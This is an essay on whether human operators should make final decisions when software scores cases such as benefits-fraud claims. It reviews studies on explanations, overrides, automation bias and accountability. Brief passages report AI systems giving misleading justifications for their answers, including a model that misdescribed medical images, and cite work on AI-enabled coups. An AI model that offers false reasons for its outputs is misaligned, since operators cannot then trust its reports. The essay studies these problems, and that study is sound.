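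Newer AI has not changed the pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with some experience of used cars to judge whether German listings were overpriced. Everyone saw the photographs, specifications and price, and an overall verdict from the language model GPT-5.1. Some also saw the model's separate verdicts from the photographs and from the specifications, some saw written explanations, and some saw both. The researchers chose the listings so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time.

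| Shown with the overall verdict | Followed the AI when it was right | Overruled it when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| An explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| Separate verdicts, each explained | 77% | 35% | 67% |

Accuracy rose because people agreed with the AI more often and the AI was usually right. Following it every time would have given 75% accuracy. People did not get better at spotting its mistakes. The separate verdicts significantly reduced how often they overruled wrong advice, and explanations reduced it by an amount small enough to be chance.

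People followed the overall verdict more often when they could see that the two separate verdicts agreed. The study was designed so that agreement made the AI no more likely to be right. This may make the participants look more gullible than they were, since two assessments based on different evidence are often more reliable when they agree. Disagreement didn't indicate whether the AI was right either. It could still have prompted people to examine the car more carefully, but there was no sign that it did.

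People also like explanations more than they benefit from them. Participants in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) rated explanations as helpful, but reported using them more often when the AI was right (55.5%) than when it was wrong (48.1%). A few did catch errors this way, including one who wrote that reading the explanations sometimes exposed faults in the AI's logic.

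A system that reaches a wrong answer will usually give reasons for it, and it can also give bad reasons for a correct answer. Barot cites a 2024 study of a model that diagnosed patients from medical images, often correctly, while misdescribing the images.

None of this supports hiding the file from operators. In the car experiment, all 240 participants saw the evidence, and the researchers varied only what the AI added. The results show that a system's argument for its own answer is a poor substitute for evidence, because an operator may find it convincing without checking it. Mishra and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's reliance on AI depends more on whether they can verify a claim than on whether they get an explanation. An operator can check "Rent of £14,400 a month, page 3 of the form" in a few seconds, but may have no way to check a fluent paragraph about an unusual financial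 profile.

Operators can also learn where a system tends to fail. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people adjusted how far they relied on a language model after a few rounds of learning the right answers. Benefits officers rarely get such feedback, because nobody tells them which of the claimants they refused were honest. An office could have them study closed cases instead. Barot describes a 2022 experiment in which people studied selected examples of a model's successes and failures and became better at deciding when to leave an answer to the model.

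### Reason codes

Credit scoring has long used a shorter kind of explanation. American credit scores come with reason codes, which are standard phrases, such as "too many recent applications for credit", for the factors that lowered the score most. Lenders use them to tell applicants why they were rejected, as US law requires.

In a simple scoring system that adds up points, one way to choose the codes is to see where the applicant falls furthest below the maximum. Another is to compare her with the average applicant. The two methods can give different answers, as in this invented case:

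| Factor | Her points | Below the maximum | Below the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 90 | 60 | 5 |
| Length of credit history | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Current debts | 60 | 20 | 15 |

The loan applicant's main problem is her payment record if she is measured against the maximum, but her short credit history if she is measured against the average. Both statements are true, but a loan officer will probably take a poor payment record more seriously, so whoever chose the comparison has influenced the loan decision.

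A code also names a factor without showing the record behind it. "Payment record" could refer to a missed payment by another customer with the same name. The officer can discover this only if she can get from the code to the entry itself, which shows the date and the account.

### Highlighting selected facts

Software can pick out the facts in a file that matter most instead of giving a score or a reason. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making* (Guo and Spiess, 2026) analyses this approach mathematically. In its model, the software has access to everything about a case but can show the reader only a limited number of facts. A naive reader takes these facts at face value, while a sophisticated reader also considers why the software chose them. For example, if the software highlights tax records only when they contradict the form, a sophisticated officer who sees no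 tax record will infer that the record matches the form, but a naive one will not.

Guo and Spiess recommend designing for the naive reader, because the best selection for a sophisticated reader can be extremely hard to compute and can badly mislead a naive one. They tested simpler methods in a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul. Choosing up to ten facts for each home cut the simulated readers' losses by more than half, compared with showing the same facts about every home. It also did better than showing all 43 available facts.

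Showing fewer facts can be better because a true fact may mislead. A large garden usually raises the price of a house, so mentioning it misleads readers about the rare house where it doesn't. But the software can leave the garden out for this reason only if it already has a good estimate of the price. If that estimate is wrong, the software may hide the facts that would have exposed the mistake. The simulation involved no real readers, so it can't show how officers would respond.

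Highlighting has a clear advantage over a written summary because the reader can check each highlighted fact against the file, whereas a language model writing a summary may invent something. Guo and Spiess acknowledge that the selection can still mislead the reader if the designer's aims differ from the reader's. An office can reduce this risk by highlighting facts within the full file, so that the officer can also read what the software did not highlight.

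### Evidence for and against

In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed that decision systems stop recommending answers. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) summarises his complaint that the usual system will "recommend and defend", which pushes people to accept its answer without question or reject it outright. Under his alternative, evaluative AI, the system presents evidence for and against each possibility and leaves the conclusion to the operator. The fraud officer might see that the claimant's rent exceeds their declared income, which suggests fraud, and that bank statements show a relative paying part of the rent, which suggests an honest mistake.

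Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, tested the idea on 290 people, who judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. A control group had no AI, and everyone else had help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Some received a recommendation, either alone or with an explanation or a tool for exploring alternatives. Others could explore the evidence without a recommendation. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

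The groups did differ in how much evidence they required to accept a theme. Signal detection theory separates this standard from the ability to tell true cases from false ones. If H is the share of true cases a person accepts and F the share of false ones, her ability is d′ = Z(H) − Z(F) and her standard is c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)], where Z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. A lower c means she needs less evidence.

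Two imaginary officers, each judging 100 fraudulent and 100 honest claims, show why accuracy can conceal this difference:

| | Frauds caught | Honest claimants accused | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict officer | 60 | 20 | 70% | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Lenient standard of proof | 80 | 40 | 70% | 1.1 | −0.3 |

The two officers are equally accurate only because half of these claims are fraudulent. In the benefits office, where 9,900 of the 10,000 claims are honest, the second officer would catch 20 more frauds than the first and accuse 1,980 more honest people.

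In the experiment, a recommendation lowered c by 0.19 compared with no AI, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. Evidence without a recommendation did not change c significantly. People who knew more about the task made better judgements, but their standard of evidence was no more stable.

Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, though it isn't always harmful. Their participants started out very reluctant to accept a theme, so the recommendations moved them towards a more neutral standard. In a benefits office, where accepting "fraud" too readily hurts innocent people, the same shift would be a serious problem.

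Evaluative AI also takes longer. Participants without a recommendation spent 48.5 seconds on each puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who received only a recommendation. Real files take much longer than word puzzles, so an office may have time to use the method only for claims it is about to refuse.

The research is still at an early stage. In a position paper, *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose that several models, drawing on different sources, should debate the competing hypotheses. This might make it harder for a single model to leave out inconvenient evidence. But models that learned from the same records could all miss the same thing, and the officer would still need the file to find it.

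## The case for a human final decision

An officer who can see the evidence is better able to decide a claim, but that doesn't mean she should decide it. The office could let her correct mistakes in the file and leave the rest to the software. People who want her to make the final decision give at least five reasons, and each requires something different of her.

### Someone must be answerable

A claimant whom the office wrongly refuses may want to know who is responsible. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) considered this question for machines that learn from experience. He argued that someone can justly be held responsible only if she knew the particular facts surrounding her action and could choose freely among alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine can meet this condition because the operating manual describes what the machine will do. A man who burns his house down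 with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is responsible. When a machine changes its own rules as it runs, neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody has enough control over the machine to be fairly blamed.

The obvious remedy is to have a person check every output and take responsibility for it. A system can still be useful when experts are available to check it. The benefits office employs fraud officers and still uses software to pick out 585 claims from 10,000 for them to examine. Matthias dismisses the remedy too quickly when he calls it "the trivial solution" in a footnote. He argues that if every machine could have an expert to control it, nobody would need the machine, and his example is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas without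 a senior pathologist.

Matthias's better objection is that people can't supervise a machine that knows more than they do or works too fast for them to follow. In his examples, such as radar-based flight control, the machine's advantage comes from the task, but an office that shows its officer only a score chooses to give the software that advantage. The officer doesn't know the facts of the case, so by Matthias's standard it would be unjust to hold her responsible for the outcome.

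The responsible person need not be the one who acts last. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to define a phrase that diplomats and campaigners had used about autonomous weapons without agreeing what it meant. They start by denying that a person has control merely because she is "in the loop". Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on may have no idea what she is doing. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control:

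- **Tracking.** The system must respond to the relevant human reasons for acting and to the facts that bear on them. One image classifier told wolves from huskies by looking for snow in the background. It failed this condition, however many photographs it got right, because it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do, and must also understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

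The same person has to understand the system's limits and accept responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. A benefits office could easily have the same problem. The supplier's engineers might know that the model misreads yearly rents but assume that officers will notice, while the officers know they will answer for every refusal but assume that the model reads rents correctly.

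For the fraud officer to be answerable on this account, she must know what mistakes the system tends to make, be able to stop a refusal, and realise that the refusal will count as hers. But the manager who chose the threshold could satisfy the tracing condition instead. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a weapon could in principle be under meaningful human control even if nobody approves each attack just before it happens, though they doubt that commanders currently understand such weapons well enough. Their theory therefore supports human control without requiring a human final decision. Meaningful control also does not guarantee good conduct, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it.

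### The moral crumple zone

A rule that makes the last person in the process answerable may also put the blame on the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the operator takes the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

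In 1979 a valve jammed open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, although the automated system received that information. The operators had to infer the level from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor core melted. Less than two weeks later, the Los Angeles Times attributed the accident mainly to human error in a front-page headline.

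In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them raised the nose and stalled the aircraft. At extreme angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and turned off the stall warning, so the warning came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. All 228 people on board died. Under US regulations, the pilot is "the final authority" on the operation of an aircraft, although software controls a modern airliner for most of a flight. Elish argues that pilots now share control of the aircraft with software but still bear responsibility for it alone.

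Her cases show that this can happen, but not how often. She chose famous accidents and looked mainly at how the press and official reports described them. In her counterexample, a 1980s radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while showing the technician a reading of no dose. The blame fell on the software and the manufacturer, partly because investigators had months to find the cause before the story became public. A fraud officer who sees only a score is as badly informed as that technician, but her signature on the refusal makes her easier to blame.

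In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to Elish, Uber's software had misidentified the pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was switched off while Uber's system was driving. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators concluded that she had been streaming a television show on her phone, so she was not simply a scapegoat, but Uber had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

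Fear of blame can also change what operators decide. Barot points out that an operator who would be penalised for departing from the system's answer has a reason to accept it. If the fraud officer will face an inquiry when she pays a flagged claim that proves fraudulent, but not when she refuses an honest one, she will learn to refuse flagged claims. Making her answerable may then reduce the independence that was supposed to justify her role. Barot concludes that the system's designers and the organisation that uses it should share responsibility. A benefits office could begin by recording who approved the model, who set the threshold and what the officer could see when she signed.

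### Facts outside the data

In a 1954 book on whether clinicians or formulas predict better, the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that confidently predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on a particular evening. Someone who learns that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, because broken legs are too rare to have appeared in its data and it does not account for them.

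Each such exception is rare, but there are many kinds. Suppose housing claims have 50 kinds, each occurring independently in one claim in 1,000. About 5% of claims (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) would then have at least one. If flagged claims are typical in this respect, nearly 30 of the 585 will contain a fact that the model has never learned to use. For instance, a woman's records might show two addresses because she has fled a violent partner.

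The broken leg is a convincing example because a doctor can confirm it and because it almost completely determines whether the professor goes out. The officer needs a fact like that, the time to look for it, and the power to act on it. Her impression that a claimant sounded evasive on the telephone is also outside the data, but it is neither easy to confirm nor a reliable sign of fraud.

The main objection is that people treat too many cases as broken-leg exceptions. Meehl used the broken-leg example in a book that otherwise favoured formulas, and later research mostly supported him. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a 1996 preface in which Meehl reports that no more than 5% of 136 studies favoured the clinician. *Clinical versus statistical prediction*, a 2005 review of his work, found that his early conclusion "has stood up extremely well". These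 studies mostly compared human judgement with a formula, so a person might still improve on the formula by correcting it only when she has a decisive fact. The loan specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment lost accuracy when they overruled the AI, but they had no information that the AI lacked.

Newer software also weakens the argument. A language model can read every letter in a claimant's file, so its data may include a fact that Meehl's formula would have missed. But the woman who fled her partner may not have told any office why she moved, in which case the reason would not be in the file. The claimant is the person most likely to know about an exception, so Meehl's example is becoming a better argument for asking her before refusing the claim than for having an officer reread the same documents.

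### A prediction does not settle what to do

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, distinguished deciding from choosing. Deciding, in his sense, is a kind of calculation, so a computer can do it. Choosing takes judgement, which can weigh considerations that have no common measure. He thought people should not give computers tasks that require wisdom, even if the computers sometimes reached the right answer.

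A fraud score of 60% is not enough to decide whether the benefits office should refuse a claim. As with the bank's loans, the right threshold depends on how much worse one kind of error is than the other. Two offices that agree on the probability of fraud could therefore make different decisions about the same claim.

Doctors have used the same medical score to make different decisions. In 2005 the American pain specialist Lynn Webster published the Opioid Risk Tool, a short questionnaire for estimating the risk that a patient will misuse opioid painkillers. Webster has said that he meant it to identify patients who might need closer observation, but some doctors have used high scores as grounds for refusing patients the drugs or taking them off them. The same score can therefore lead to closer observation, which a patient in severe pain might welcome, or to the loss of her medication, which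 could be disastrous for her. Barot argues that court decisions must likewise take account of ethics, social context and long-term consequences as well as likelihoods.

To choose in Weizenbaum's sense, an officer must know how each outcome would affect the claimant. She also needs options beyond accepting or rejecting the software's suggestion, such as paying the claim while she investigates it.

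However, this argument does not require the choice to come at the end. A legislature or the head of the office could decide how much worse it is to refuse an honest claimant than to pay a dishonest one, publish the answer and apply it to everyone. If officers choose for themselves, one may refuse claims when the probability of fraud is above 50% and another only when it is above 80%, so a claimant at 60% will win or lose depending on who opens her file. Voters can also remove a minister whose values they dislike, but not a fraud officer. This objection seems right about the general question of how cautious to be.

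The argument for letting a rule decide is less convincing when the harm varies from one claimant to another. Losing housing benefit could mean eviction for a family without savings, but only inconvenience for a man about to move in with his sister. A rule can take savings and children into account, but the people who write it won't foresee every situation, so someone has to deal with the claims they didn't anticipate.

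### Judgement of the individual case

Reuben Binns argues in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2020) that the best reason for human involvement is individual justice, which requires a decision-maker to assess each case on its own merits and not by generalising from others. A statistical model cannot do this because it assesses a claimant from data on past claimants with similar recorded characteristics, and adding more variables only makes that group smaller. Binns concludes that only human judgement can serve individual justice, though he accepts that individual justice can conflict with other aims, such as consistency.

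The American law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson give a more political reason in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019). They expect arguments from human accuracy to weaken as machines improve, so they look for one that would hold even if machines made fewer mistakes than people. They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be liable to judgement in the same way. Jurors meet this condition because they could one day be defendants. Software cannot be put on trial, so a defendant it judges has not been judged by an equal, however accurate it is.

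The officer can give individual justice only if she can notice features of the claim that no designer listed in advance and is free to depart from the usual treatment because of them. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument also requires that she could find herself in the claimant's place, and she can hardly imagine being there if she knows nothing about the claimant's life.

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer has argued that all judgement relies on generalisation, including judgement that looks individual. An officer who believes a claimant because his story is detailed and consistent is drawing on her experience that such stories are usually true. Unlike most software, she can notice halfway through a conversation that her generalisation does not fit this claimant, and drop it. That is an advantage, but a smaller one than Binns's definition suggests.

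Role reversal has a different weakness, since many officials will never be in the position of the people they judge. A visa caseworker decides whether foreigners may enter a country where she already has the right to live. If role reversal requires that she could actually face such a decision herself, her decisions fail the test as well as the software's. If it requires only that she might have been born somewhere else, almost any human being would pass.

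Requiring a human decision can also lead to more errors. Suppose that software would wrongly refuse 50 honest claimants a year and officers would wrongly refuse 200. If the office required an officer to decide every claim, 150 more people a year would wrongly lose their benefit. Many claimants would not accept that. One compromise is to let the software decide and to offer a hearing, before the refusal takes effect, to anyone who wants one. This respects claimants who care about being judged by a person without imposing the extra errors on the rest, but the office must tell claimants plainly that software made the decision and give them time to respond.

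### Many people who can refuse

A government that wants to do something unlawful normally needs many people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse. On 9 November 1989 Harald Jäger, who ran passport control at a crossing in the Berlin Wall, faced a growing crowd, could not get clear orders, and opened the gate. An automatic gate would have stayed shut until someone with access changed its instructions. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warn that AI able to do the work of soldiers and officials would let a small group seize power without their cooperation.

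Having many decision-makers can also prevent one mistake from affecting every decision about a person. In a hypothetical example, 100,000 creditworthy people each apply to five banks, and each bank wrongly refuses 10% of them.

| | Wrongful refusals | People refused by all five banks |
|---|---|---|
| The banks make independent errors | 50,000 | 1 |
| The banks use the same system | 50,000 | 10,000 |

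The banks make the same number of mistakes in both rows, but with a shared system the same 10,000 people suffer all of them. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that this kind of exclusion is the main moral problem with arbitrary algorithms. A single eccentric loan officer does less harm, because the people she wrongly rejects can go to another bank.

Human errors are not independent either, because five officers with the same prejudice will refuse the same people. If all five also see the shared score, much of the protection disappears. For example, if each officer overrides one refusal in ten at random, about 5,900 of the 10,000 people whom the system wrongly refuses will still be refused by all five banks (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

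This argument holds only if operators can recognise an abuse or an error and can refuse without ruining their careers. The Polish employment advisers had the authority to override their profiling software, but some of their managers prohibited it. Refusal is also a better safeguard when operators can talk to one another, because by comparing strange cases they may discover that what each took for an accident is the result of a policy.

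The best objection to a human final decision comes from places where local officials abused their discretion. In the American South before 1965, county registrars judged whether citizens had passed the literacy tests for voting, and many used this power to keep Black citizens off the electoral roll. The Voting Rights Act protected people there by taking discretion away from local officials. It suspended the tests across much of the region and allowed the federal government to send its own examiners.

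An office can reduce this danger by letting its officers pay claims that the software would refuse, but not refuse claims that it would pay. A prejudiced officer could still favour people she liked, and a corrupt one could sell approvals, so the office would have to audit the payments.

### When the operator sees only a score

If a benefits office shows its fraud officer only a score, she has authority in name only, and most of the reasons for giving her the final decision no longer apply. Some apply again if she can open the file, and others only if she can speak to the claimant.

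| Reason for a human decision | With only a score | With the file | With contact as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is answerable | Only the people who chose the system and the threshold can fairly answer | The officer can too, if she has enough time and power | She can also explain the decision in person |
| Facts outside the data | She can use only general knowledge | She can use facts that the software did not read or understand | She can learn facts that nobody recorded |
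| A prediction doesn't settle what to do | She can choose if the stakes are much the same for everyone | She can weigh the stakes that appear in the records | She can ask what a refusal would mean |
| Individual judgement | She cannot tell apart two claimants with the same score | She can judge them on paper | She can hear them |
| Many people can refuse | She can refuse to take part, but cannot identify individual errors | She can refuse in a particular case | She can hear complaints that reveal a pattern |

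An operator who sees only a bare output can sometimes still recognise a fault. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, reported a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would begin with far more than five. His general knowledge of attacks helped him even though he knew little about these particular signals. Similarly, a fraud officer who saw the number of flags triple overnight could suspect a fault and ask the office to stop issuing refusals, though she still couldn't tell which of the flagged claimants were honest.

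Officials who see only a score are also least able to prevent deliberate abuse. An official who knows that a system penalises foreigners can refuse to use it, but the Dutch officials who saw only high scores could not know that nationality had raised them.

Contact with a claimant reveals their accent and appearance, which may trigger the prejudices that race-blind charging is meant to prevent. But withholding names may also do harm if it makes prosecutors harsher towards suspects, as Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggested it might.

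Interviews also take time. Half an hour with each of the 585 flagged claimants would take about 290 hours, or nearly eight weeks of one officer's work. If the officer first read the files and cleared 400 of the claims, she could interview the other 185 claimants in about 93 hours. Interviews matter most for claimants the office is about to refuse, because those it is going to pay have little need to explain themselves.

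## The case for letting the system decide, and the record of human overrides

An officer who can overrule the software will correct some of its mistakes, but she will also reject some outputs that were right. Suppose that she catches 40% of the wrong outputs and wrongly rejects 5% of the right ones. Every claim ends in either payment or refusal, so rejecting a wrong output puts it right. With these invented rates, she would have the following effect on 10,000 claims:

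| Accuracy of the system alone | Errors she corrects | Errors she introduces | Accuracy with her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 800 | 400 | 84% |
| 90% | 400 | 450 | 89.5% |
| 99% | 40 | 495 | 94.45% |

The officer is equally skilled in all three rows. Her overrides start to do more harm than good because a better system leaves her fewer mistakes to catch and more correct outputs to change wrongly. Similarly, most of the office's fraud flags were false because the base rate of fraud was low.

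Suppose a system is right in a share a of cases, and an officer reviewing its outputs catches a share c of its errors and rejects a share r of its correct outputs. Accuracy with the officer is a(1 − r) + (1 − a)c, so she improves on the system only if a is below c/(c + r). If she catches 40% of errors and rejects 5% of correct outputs, that threshold is 0.40/0.45, or about 89%. To improve on a system that is 99% accurate, an officer who catches 40% of its errors must wrongly reject fewer than about one correct output in 250.

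People who would let the system decide can accept that officers catch real mistakes. They argue that an office can replace its software every year, while its officers' judgement improves slowly, if at all. A right to override that protects claimants today may therefore harm them in a few years, and the office won't notice unless it keeps measuring the effects of overrides.

The calculation assumes that the officer's two rates stay the same as the system improves. But a better system may make subtler errors that she catches less often, or she may learn to trust it and reject fewer of its correct outputs. The record of operators' overrides is evidence of how good they are in practice.

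### Hiring managers and judges

The loan specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment knew nothing that the AI didn't, so their poor overrides are weak evidence about operators who know things the system doesn't. Hiring managers may be such operators, because they interview applicants. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms that introduced an online test for applicants to a low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An algorithm turned each applicant's answers into a green, yellow or red rating. Managers had the rating as well as the interview and the CV, and could hire whomever they preferred.

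The test contained useful information. Workers hired after a firm introduced it stayed substantially longer than those hired without it. Longer stays matter in this job because the median worker leaves after 99 days, including several weeks of paid training.

Hoffman and colleagues then counted exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant when a green one had applied and was still without a job. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. If managers had made exceptions only when an interview revealed something valuable, those who made more of them should have hired better workers. Exceptions also brought no gain in hourly output at the firms that supplied those figures, which employed about a quarter of the workers. This is evidence against the possibility that managers were accepting shorter stays in return for higher productivity.

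The study's main weakness is that its records don't include job offers. A manager who offered the job to every green applicant, and hired a yellow one only after they had all declined, would appear to have overruled the test. The researchers tried to allow for this statistically. The study also compares managers who often overrule the test with those who seldom do, rather than taking discretion away from some managers at random, so it can't show how a firm would fare if it banned exceptions.

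Judges who set bail also know things the software does not, since they may see the defendant and hear from the lawyers. It is hard to measure how well they use this knowledge, because a defendant who stays in jail cannot miss a hearing. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed a method for dealing with these missing outcomes. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

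A court could in principle allow overrides only by the judges who are good at them. It would need many decisions from each judge to tell skill from luck, since among 50 judges who overrode at random, a few would have excellent records. It would also have to explain to a defendant why his judge could not override the software when another judge in the same court could.

Some overrides that look like poor predictions may have another purpose. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) examined the use of risk scores in sentencing. Judges changed their sentences in response to the scores but systematically departed from the recommendations. In particular, they were lenient towards young defendants, who are more likely to reoffend but whom courts have long regarded as less to blame. The scores brought no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment.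 An earlier version of the study also reported that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

Recommendations can also change a judge's incentives. Albright (2023) compared bail decisions made with and without a recommendation. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, perhaps because judges get less of the blame when a defendant reoffends if they followed the software. But some judges followed the recommendations more than others, and the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores grew. If every judge had followed the recommendations, defendants with the same recommendation would have been treated alike.

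### Teams that do worse than the AI alone

The largest collection of evidence is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

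Vaccaro and colleagues expressed the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. Teams of people and AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). The teams outperformed both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

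Two tasks from one of the experiments show the difference:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so its accuracy can't explain why people worsened its results in one and greatly improved them in the other. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, operators are least able to supervise a system on tasks they do badly, which are the tasks an office has most reason to buy a system for.

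Someone who gets advice from a more accurate AI can do better just by following it every time, so the gain over people alone is less impressive than it looks. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why a person should then be involved at all, apart from legal and ethical reasons.

In the typical experiment, people had little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten had any condition in which participants learned the right answers. The typical participant judged 30 cases in a single session, without practice. Human–AI teams tended to do slightly better than the better partner alone when they had feedback (g = 0.12) and slightly worse when they didn't (−0.17), though neither figure was clearly different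 from zero. When the AI explained its answers, the gap was wider, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without.

None of the papers varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them might explain this pattern. If feedback is the cause, the pessimistic average still applies to most benefits offices, because their officers rarely get feedback. In an office that gave its officers feedback, the same people might make better overrides.

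### Doctors and autonomous AI

Results in medicine look similar. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but that clinicians and AI together outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected, according to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that doctors working with language models did not consistently outperform the models alone, but called the evidence preliminary.

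In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. Drawing on such findings, they argue that AI alone is likely to provide better care than doctors, with or without AI, in the cognitive parts of medicine, such as taking a history, making a diagnosis, choosing tests and treatments, and managing chronic disease. They expect AI to be ready to work autonomously in "some, maybe many" kinds of medical work by 2030.

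Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises evidence for letting the system decide. OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians tested on 302 of those cases did so in 15.9%. On 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians, who had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. In a trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under ordinary care.

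The essay gives two reasons why a supervising doctor might make the AI's results worse. Experts tend to distrust advice from an algorithm even when they know it is more accurate, and doctors who rely on AI may lose the skill they need to check it. Researchers have already seen this loss among doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI.

Two of the four authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, an AI health company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases, that some recent studies found that doctors did as well as AI or better, and that language models still behave unpredictably when testers try to mislead them. Its comparison with doctors who can't consult a textbook is especially weak, because no hospital forbids doctors from consulting one.

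The physician Sumant Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, replied that doing better on measurable steps does not necessarily make patients healthier. In a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, a language model improved clinicians' documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment failed just as often. This is a good reason to demand trials that measure patients' health, but it isn't evidence against autonomous AI in particular, because the model only advised the clinicians. The head of the American Medical Association, John Whyte, appealed instead to what patients want. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), he doubted that anyone with chest pain would choose to be treated by a language model.

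Doctors would be valuable supervisors of AI if they reliably caught its mistakes. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers put serious errors into the advice for three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

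Both groups received the faulty advice, so the trial measures the benefit of a warning, not the harm from the errors. The heart-sound trial gives a better idea of that harm, because physicians' accuracy fell steeply as the AI got worse. The warning came from other AI models, which could be used without a doctor. If three models can identify doubtful advice, a hospital could let the AI handle the other cases itself.

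### Child-protection workers who caught the errors

The best evidence for human overrides comes from a software fault at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced software that gives families a risk score from 1 to 20, based on public records such as earlier contact with the welfare and justice systems. It later discovered that a fault had turned some of the model's inputs into zeros, so staff had seen wrong scores for some families. Deliberately introducing such errors into real cases would have been unethical, but because these were accidental, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) could use the records to examine how staff responded.

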